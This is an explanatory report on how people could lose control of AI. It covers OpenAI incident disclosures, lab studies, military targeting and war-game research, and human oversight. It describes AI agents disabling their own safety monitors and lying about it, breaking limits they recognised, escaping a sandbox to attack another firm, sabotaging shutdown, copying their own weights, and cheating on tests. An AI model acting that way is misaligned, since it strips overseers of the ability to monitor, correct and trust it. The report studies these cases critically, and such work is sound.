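*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models in September 2026 under a new disclosure framework, starting with six incidents. By 16 October the list had reached 19. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

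In two of the June incidents, an agent acted despite objections in its own reasoning. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it, although its chain of thought contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The other made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

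The list also includes failures by AI models that OpenAI uses to check other models. The automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's responses as correct. In a case from 6 October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. Companies that want AI to supervise AI because people cannot read everything therefore also need a way to check the supervising models.

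On 20 October OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during ordinary internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and may have taken that instruction too far. Three days later, an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company said it had no satisfying explanation, and could not tell whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

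In most of the 19 incidents, the agents departed from human intentions and OpenAI did not notice at the time. The October cases caused little harm, but they matter because the agents removed the means by which people keep track of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a system's undermining of the controls on it as the mark of *active* loss of control. The agents did this on a very small scale, and OpenAI could still stop them.

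Lists of AI incidents show that a behaviour happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says that by May 2026 METR had catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 came from the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split reflects what the two companies publish more than whose models behave worse, because a company that searches hard and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

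The totals are also easy to confuse because OpenAI has written about another set of 19 events, from cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of those, and another company's models for the remaining 17.

### Cheating under controlled conditions

Experiments are better than incident lists for finding out how often models misbehave and what prompts it. In early tests by Apollo Research, recounted by Fortune (2026), researchers strongly instructed models to pursue a goal, and several then tried to disable oversight or deceived their developers. Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server and lied about it when confronted. A sceptic could reasonably attribute this behaviour to the strong instructions.

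In a 2025 experiment, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish explicitly told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, but it still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. Few engineers would accept an emergency stop that failed that often.

Also in 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. This makes laboratory figures hard to interpret, since a model may behave better because it recognises the test, or worse because it treats the scenario as a game. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a test, which means that a model can also be dangerous when it wrongly believes it is in a test.

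More recent figures come from tests in which nobody urged the models to misbehave. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent. In at least half of its attempts, Sol noticed the rule it was breaking and broke it anyway. Cheating in a test is a mild offence, but stating a rule more clearly will not stop an agent that knowingly breaks it.

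Tests of single agents can also miss what agents do in groups. In July, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents that were low on computing budget to sacrifice their own tasks. The investigators think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

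This strengthens the second premise of the argument for oversight, that testing cannot yet rule out unintended behaviour. A developer could test an agent alone, find little cheating, and then deploy it among agents that cheat. However, the July incident was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much of the cheating the group caused.

In all the laboratory tests, AI agents acted in ways people had not intended. Because the researchers were watching, they kept track of the agents and could still end the experiments.

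### A warning or a failure of management?

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". Transformer, a publication about AI, called it a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control. Transformer's description is right if loss of control covers any autonomous action that the developers did not intend, but the incident falls well short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

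Recorded Future regards the incident mainly as a failure of governance. The agents used techniques that human attackers already use, and showed no sign of an independent, malicious objective. A company that removes a model's behavioural safeguards for a test should rely more on strict isolation, limited resources and automatic cut-offs. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but OpenAI has admitted that monitors were missing, which supports it. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI added only after the incident, should be standard.

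Some commentators argued that the agents had only done what OpenAI told them to. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research disagreed, telling Scientific American that an attack on an outside firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that people always expected misaligned AI to follow its literal task to a harmful end. Wiener's bottle factory went wrong in this way. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concluded in July that the models understood their constraints and worked around them, and the later study of their reasoning supports this.

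The agents attempted the break-in because they were misaligned, and they succeeded because of poor management. Researchers still disagree about whether better management will be enough for future models. Kapoor and Narayanan think known techniques would have prevented the July incident, and they are probably right about that case. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who expect more incidents as agents become more capable, even if companies improve their security.

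OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows how both could be right. Suppose that half of all agents in a test would compromise the infrastructure without the standard protections. A hundredfold reduction would lower that to one agent in 200, which is a great improvement but still leaves 50 in a test with 10,000 agents. In July, a single agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

The October cases are harder to explain as poor management alone. Those agents were doing routine coding, not a hacking test with the safeguards removed, and they disabled part of the monitoring that better management would depend on. One of them also gave a false answer to the person in charge. Two cases with no agreed explanation cannot establish a trend, but they show that the problem also occurs outside tests in which a model is asked to attack something.

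Some evidence also counts against the more alarming forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Fortune that the July incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. In early 2026 METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but added that similar behaviours might have gone undetected. Anthropic later found that an early version of the same model had broken into a real system in January. The break-in was not a catastrophe, so METR's estimate may still be sound, but it shows how much such estimates depend on what people have found.

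Monitoring may also become harder, as monitors that would have caught the July agents may be less useful on later models. OpenAI's reassurance about July relies on monitors that read the agents' reasoning, in which the agents wrote down their plans, doubts and excitement. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI evaluated Astra, its next major model, it found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

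## How could people lose control of AI in military use?

People could lose control of military AI even if every system has the goal its owners wanted. A weapon can misinterpret an unfamiliar scene, software can rush officers through decisions that are formally theirs, and two automated forces can each escalate in response to the other. Misalignment matters more when a military gives general-purpose agents broad permissions, because those agents choose their own steps.

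### Weapons in unfamiliar conditions

Weapons that recognise targets rely on set rules or on what they learned from examples, and both reflect the conditions their designers expected. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe the "brittleness" of AI models, meaning that their performance can drop rapidly when conditions change in ways a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testing can make this worse. If engineers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may do badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them.

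People can control an automated weapon by deciding where and for how long to use it, and a crew that is watching can also intervene just before it fires. That last chance to intervene may offer little protection. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can track, classify and fire at targets automatically, shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and poor communications left them without wider information about who was flying where.

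A US Defense Science Board review added that the system was designed for heavy missile attacks and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even if the system erred very rarely, it was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. These are the best-established cases of this kind because official inquiries had access to the crews and the records. People were present and could have held fire when the Tornado was shot down and its crew killed.

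A Russian drone attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and it may have left nobody that last chance. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published in August, Ukrainian experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it picked its exact target, such as a propane tank, by recognising objects it had learned from examples. Both armies already used machine vision widely, but only to lock on to a target that an operator had chosen.

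The experts found no antenna that would have let an operator control such drones, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. The drones contained small Nvidia computers, and the experts said the code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that this drone hit a wall on its way to the station and that its debris killed them.

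The deaths are well established. Autonomous targeting is probable, but one side in the war collected and interpreted the evidence, and the many news stories all repeat the same investigation. It is also unclear whether the drone did anything its operators did not intend, since they had sent it to attack a petrol station. If the experts are right, though, the operators had given up the ability to call it back.

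### Software that sets the pace

Even when an officer makes the final decision to attack, a decision-support system can determine most of what that decision is based on. The software collects images, intercepted messages and reports, picks out possible targets, ranks them and recommends some for attack. The officer can reject a recommendation, but needs time and a source of information other than the software to judge whether it is sound.

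The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used this arrangement on a very large scale. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources and prioritised targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional layer of reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

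The military itself has publicised the number of targets and its use of AI, so neither is in much doubt. But the number of targets does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one, because many teams can work at once and planners could have studied some sites long before the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who judged, without measurements, that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

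The worst known mistake came on the first day, when a strike on a girls' school in the southern city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but as of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and AI's part in the strike has not been established. If the main cause was old intelligence, someone with a recent photograph and a few minutes to look at it might have prevented the attack, while faster software using the same intelligence would have produced the same error sooner.

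In 2019, during an American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. The survivor says they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged who was in it.

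An officer can intervene when approving each target. The chance to do so shrinks as recommendations arrive faster. It also shrinks as the software assembles more of the evidence, because the officer then has less to check that evidence against. The false report about a Chinese ship passed through several people in this way during the same war.

The software can also influence what commanders try to achieve. Feldstein argues that American leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but the war was still going on in November. The targeting software apparently performed the task people gave it, but that task was a poor substitute for winning the war. Wiener's factory owner made a similar mistake with the bottles.

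### Automated forces that provoke each other

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an automated border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the force on the other side is also automated, its sensors detect real incoming fire, and it correctly follows its own rules in responding. The first system does the same when the next shots arrive. The fighting can spread without either system making another mistake, while each commander receives an accurate report that the enemy is shooting.

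Commanders could stop the exchange if they had time to talk to each other before more units joined in, but the systems respond too quickly for that. A commander who suspects an error also faces a hard choice, because switching off the automatic response while the other side keeps firing could get people killed. People can therefore intervene most reliably before deployment, by forbidding the system to return fire without approval or by keeping it away from the border. They may be reluctant to do either if they expect the enemy's system to fire first.

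The border patrol scenario is hypothetical, and there is little evidence that this has happened between armies. The Flash Crash of 2010 is a real example of the same dynamic, but in a stock market. Simulations by Kenneth Payne of King's College London provide better evidence about military misunderstanding. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play opposing leaders and occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player was told that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Some models reasoned that their own accident could be useful because the enemy might now think them reckless. Both players moved simultaneously and gained nothing by choosing quickly, so mistakes can spread for reasons other than speed.

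### Agents with broad permissions

In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) expect militaries to use AI agents in intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. In April 2026 they still considered most agents experimental and rather limited in effectiveness. The attack on Hugging Face three months later made that assessment out of date, at least for hacking.

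In a hypothetical case, an officer asks a group of AI agents to map an enemy's supply network overnight. The agents divide up the work. One breaks into the computers of a shipping company in a neutral country because that is the quickest route to the data. Another follows a connection from a supply depot to a military command network. The officer has an excellent map by morning, but both countries' governments have discovered the intrusions.

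The officer could have limited the agents' permissions at the start, or required them to stop for approval before entering any new network. Agents with broad permissions can enter new networks without that approval. Reading the logs afterwards is a poor substitute, because there may be thousands of steps and most will look routine. The consequences are also hard to undo, since the enemy may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

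The recent civilian incidents are most relevant to this route. At OpenAI, agents recognised that an attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway, while the company lost track of them. Those agents were working for a company under test conditions, so the incident does not show how often a military agent would do the same. But a military also has reasons to remove some of a model's usual restraints, as OpenAI did for its test, because it wants the model to carry out attacks.

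The cause of a failure affects which remedy will work. The Patriot's misclassification of an aircraft was ordinary unreliability, and narrower criteria or better communications could have reduced the risk. An agent that understands a limit and breaks it to reach its goal is misaligned. More information may only make it better at getting around the limit, so people need to restrict what it can access. The two kinds of failure can look the same from outside. If software recommends bombing the wrong building, it may have misread an image, or it may have learned in training that long lists of targets earn approval. To tell which happened, investigators would need records of how the system reached its recommendation, and even those may not be enough.

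### What language models do in war games

Researchers cannot experiment on real crises, so they test language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each controlled an invented nation for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. They chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (one neutral, one starting with an invasion and one with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

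The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, scoring de-escalation at −2, military posturing at 4 and a nuclear strike at 60. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict.

Nuclear strikes were rare among the models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose them in roughly 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7 per cent of the time, and one of its explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest.

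Elbaum and Panter (2025) directly challenged this research in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They ran a simplified version of the same game with Mistral-7B, a small model, and tried two easy changes. Lowering the setting that controls randomness cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

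The experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate can change, but it tested only one model, which still escalated somewhat under every condition. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, careless or hostile wording might increase it.

Payne's 2026 study used the much newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

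At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options to make concessions, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the game's accident rule turned into all-out war.

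Deadlines seemed to make a great difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. Payne infers that safety training may set a threshold for escalation rather than forbid it. This is plausible, though the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a model can pass a test of restraint without a deadline and fail the same test with one.

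The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions and put each one to each model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

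The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the difference may reflect real nuclear doctrines. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

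The number of decisions in each game explains part of the gap between nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games and in fewer than 2 per cent of the benchmark's answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made some 32 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one use. A rate that looks low for one decision can therefore be dangerous in a system that makes many. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in model versions and study design. Payne's models were trying to win a long conflict against an opponent that was also escalating, whereas those in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice and were not shown what followed.

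Simulations can show that a model is capable of some behaviour, and that a deadline, a sentence in the prompt or a second attempt changes it. They cannot show how likely a real war is, because the models face no consequences, may recognise that they are being tested, and choose from lists of options that researchers wrote. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of escalation questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

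Comparing models with people is also difficult because the benchmark has no human answers and Payne's games had no human players. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. None of this shows how a real commander would treat a model's advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying whether a model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions, so developers cannot settle this by testing either.

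### How a leader could keep the decision and still be misled

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader who keeps that control can still be wrong about what is happening, because the decision depends on information and options that others prepare. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for disarmament, therefore says that having a human in the loop is necessary but not enough.

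People could start to lose control when they use AI to warn of an attack. AI can combine satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one picture of events. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech from July, Kimball (2026) cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who warns that such a picture may create "false confidence". When software merges data from many sources, it can hide doubts about a single sensor.

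In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He could not have reasoned this way if the display had shown only a 90 per cent likelihood of attack, without the number of missiles.

AI could also narrow the options a leader considers. Kimball describes software that gives a president a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses within minutes. Under that pressure, a leader may not think of a response missing from the menu, such as waiting for a second source. Jensen and colleagues measured instability in the answers by asking each question five times, but a leader would probably see only one answer. Nobody in the room would know if a second attempt would have replaced a nuclear threat with a diplomatic protest. Automation bias could make the problem worse, especially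 under stress.

Time pressure then makes both problems harder to correct. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation, warns that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation. If an adversary's AI seems able to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, a government may also fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and be tempted to use them early. Kimball also warns about connections between nuclear and conventional command systems. If a cyberattack meant to disrupt an air campaign hits a shared network, the victim could mistake it for an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. The overnight mapping of a supply network could cause the same misunderstanding.

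This mechanism is inferred from how such systems work, and no publicly known nuclear false alarm has been traced to modern AI. Governments reveal little about how far they have adopted the technology. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, for analysing and interpreting large amounts of data. That description could cover anything from maintenance records to early warning.

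Kimball proposes keeping AI used in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and not using AI to select nuclear targets. Disconnection would stop the software from starting a launch, but a leader could still order one based on false information from it. To avoid that mistake, the leader needs evidence that did not pass through the same software, and enough time to examine it.

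### The case that AI improves precision and restraint

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew. Software that identified aircraft more reliably might have saved the airliner, and perhaps the Tornado in 2003. Supporters of military AI argue that it can improve accuracy and reduce casualties because it can examine far more data than a tired analyst and doesn't panic.

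The Iran war provides some evidence that AI's speed is a benefit, though mainly for American crews. Brennan reports that, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Speed clearly helps a pilot who has to avoid a missile, and a false alarm then usually leads only to a detour. The benefit is much less clear when officers are deciding whom to attack.

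Evidence that AI has protected civilians is harder to find. Shabibi examined American operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but that does not show that AI was the cause, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and other aspects of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, thinks AI could help prevent such harm but says militaries rarely ask for tools designed to do so. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing work will repeat those assumptions faster. Lewis wants militaries to check the results of operations that use AI, because otherwise they cannot know whether it is making things better or worse.

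AI could also support restraint. The experiments with Mistral-7B suggest that users can make a model less aggressive, and military staff could ask a model for evidence against a strike as easily as for new targets. Faster analysis could also give people more time to think. If software reduces an hour's work to a minute, a commander can use the other 59 minutes to check the result or to strike more targets. In Iran, American commanders appear to have used much of that time to strike more targets.

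## When can a human overseer really intervene?

To intervene successfully, an overseer needs relevant information, enough understanding to recognise a fault, enough time, the authority and willingness to overrule the system, and a way to stop it without causing new harm.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have held fire, but lacked information about nearby aircraft. A manager with a complete log of an agent's 5,000 commands may not understand which ones matter. An analyst with the formal right to reject a target may still approve it because the software has been right all week and the pilots are waiting.

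AI systems need a safe way to stop, which is easy to overlook because stopping a chatbot harms nobody. A driverless taxi that halts on a level crossing puts its passengers in more danger than one that keeps moving. If someone interrupts an agent halfway through transferring a hospital's records, doctors may be unable to find some of them. Designers therefore have to work out beforehand what state a system should stop in, and sometimes it should finish its current step first.

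Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through "upstream design authority". Under this definition, a person who set the system's limits months ago can count as meaningfully involved even if they are not monitoring it when it acts.

### Control from a distance

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such distant control to be genuine. Under *tracking*, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility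 for its actions.

Suppose a commander sets an automatic gun to protect a port and wants it to spare fishing boats. If the gun holds fire when a fishing boat comes too close, it tracks the commander's reasons, even while the commander sleeps. If it can't tell a fishing boat from an attacker, tracking fails, and having a sailor press a button at each prompt doesn't fix this. Tracing requires the engineer or the commander to understand both the gun's weakness and the conditions in which it will be used. It fails if the engineer knew about the weakness but never imagined the gun in a busy port, and the commander who put it there never heard about the weakness.

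This explains why an off-duty commander may have more control than a sailor at the console. But tracking requires a system to respond reliably to human reasons. Such a system would be close to aligned, and the argument for oversight starts from the premise that developers cannot yet guarantee alignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down good reasons not to attack and then continued. Until developers can show that a system tracks human reasons, somebody needs to be able to stop it, although neither tracking nor tracing strictly requires that ability.

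### How people handle a machine's advice

Watching a machine is difficult, and it can become harder as the machine improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators to handle whatever could not be automated, including rare emergencies. Operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill to do so. Even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

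Bainbridge's essay drew on existing research rather than a new experiment. It suggested, among other remedies, that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. An operator can run a chemical plant by hand, but nobody can take over the work of thousands of AI agents that way.

More recent experiments have measured how readily people defer to AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

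People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident about it, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

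That explanation is plausible, but switching was not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to welcome advice. The results show who relied on AI most, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were also young and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

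Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. An overseer should respond to evidence of reliability as the cadets did, whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

The study suggests that some people can supervise AI better than others, but it cannot show that military training is the reason. The cadets were volunteers who took part in 2025, while the members of the public took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools. Nobody in either group was under fire or had already judged hundreds of aircraft. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who sees the software's recommendation first has no independent answer to defend and may defer more.

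Another limitation is that the experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they miss a fault when the machine raises no alarm. This second kind of automation bias matters when people supervise AI agents.

People can also trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output, so more reliable software would have saved the passengers only if the crew had believed it. The study also tried to measure such distrust, and reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who did not change their answer. Judging by the number of trials, that seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

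### Oversight on paper

Laws and official policies often assume that a person can catch a machine's errors. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found little evidence to support them. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. The policies can also do harm by making governments feel safe adopting a faulty algorithm and by reducing the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for it.

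Some groups in the West Point results make far fewer mistakes than others, which suggests that "people cannot do this" is too sweeping. But the results do not justify a policy of appointing a reviewer without checking that person's performance. Green's criticism applies most directly to people who judge individual recommendations, and less to an engineer who can shut down a whole system after a pattern of faults appears.

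Küsters and Conradie (2026) write in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that in both the United States and Israel a person formally approves or vetoes each target that AI proposes, but that this requirement often provides little real control. They argue that the number of targets, the speed of operations and the incentives inside the military leave reviewers too little time to find mistakes. They blame institutions more than software, noting that researchers had described automation bias years before armies used these systems.

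Their case relies heavily on investigative reporting, some of which is disputed. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge each target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, giving reviewers more time would help less than changing the commanders' threshold, because commanders made the most important human decision before any reviewer saw a target.

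### A thousand proposals a day

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer. Software sends one person 1,000 proposals a day, such as targets to attack or welfare payments to stop, and 2 per cent of them are wrong. In an eight-hour shift without a break, the reviewer has 28.8 seconds for each. The reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 980 good proposals.

| | Reviewer catches 80% of errors | Reviewer catches 30% of errors |
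|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 4 | 14 |
| Good proposals rejected | 49 | 49 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 25% | 11% |

Both reviewers are in the loop and approve or reject every proposal, so on paper they provide the same oversight. An outsider who knew only this could not tell whether 4 errors or 14 got through each day.

The false alarms also affect the reviewer's willingness to intervene. Even the better reviewer is wrong in three out of four rejections, so colleagues will mostly experience the review as needless delay. A reviewer who wants fewer complaints can approve more. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues also suggests that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which gives the reviewer another reason to approve.

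Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from approving a wrong proposal compared with blocking a good one. The better reviewer blocks about three good proposals for every wrong one, and the weaker reviewer blocks about eight. Even the weaker reviewer is worth having if a wrong proposal means bombing a family's home, but neither is worth having if it means putting an email in the wrong folder.

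Better software may help more than a better reviewer. If 10 per cent of 1,000 proposals were wrong, a reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the errors would still approve 20 wrong proposals. That is more than the weaker reviewer would approve with the more accurate software. An error rate of 10 per cent is plausible in war. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, whom Küsters and Conradie cite, says only about 90 per cent of the targets identified in Israel's campaign in Gaza were legitimate.

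A more accurate machine can therefore reduce harm even if, as Bainbridge feared, it makes its overseer less attentive. This is less reassuring if the few remaining errors are the most serious ones or all arrive together. The example also assumes that proposals come at a steady rate. If 500 came in one hour, the reviewer would have 7.2 seconds for each, about as long as Horowitz and Kahn gave people to glance at one aircraft.

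### How OpenAI missed the early signs

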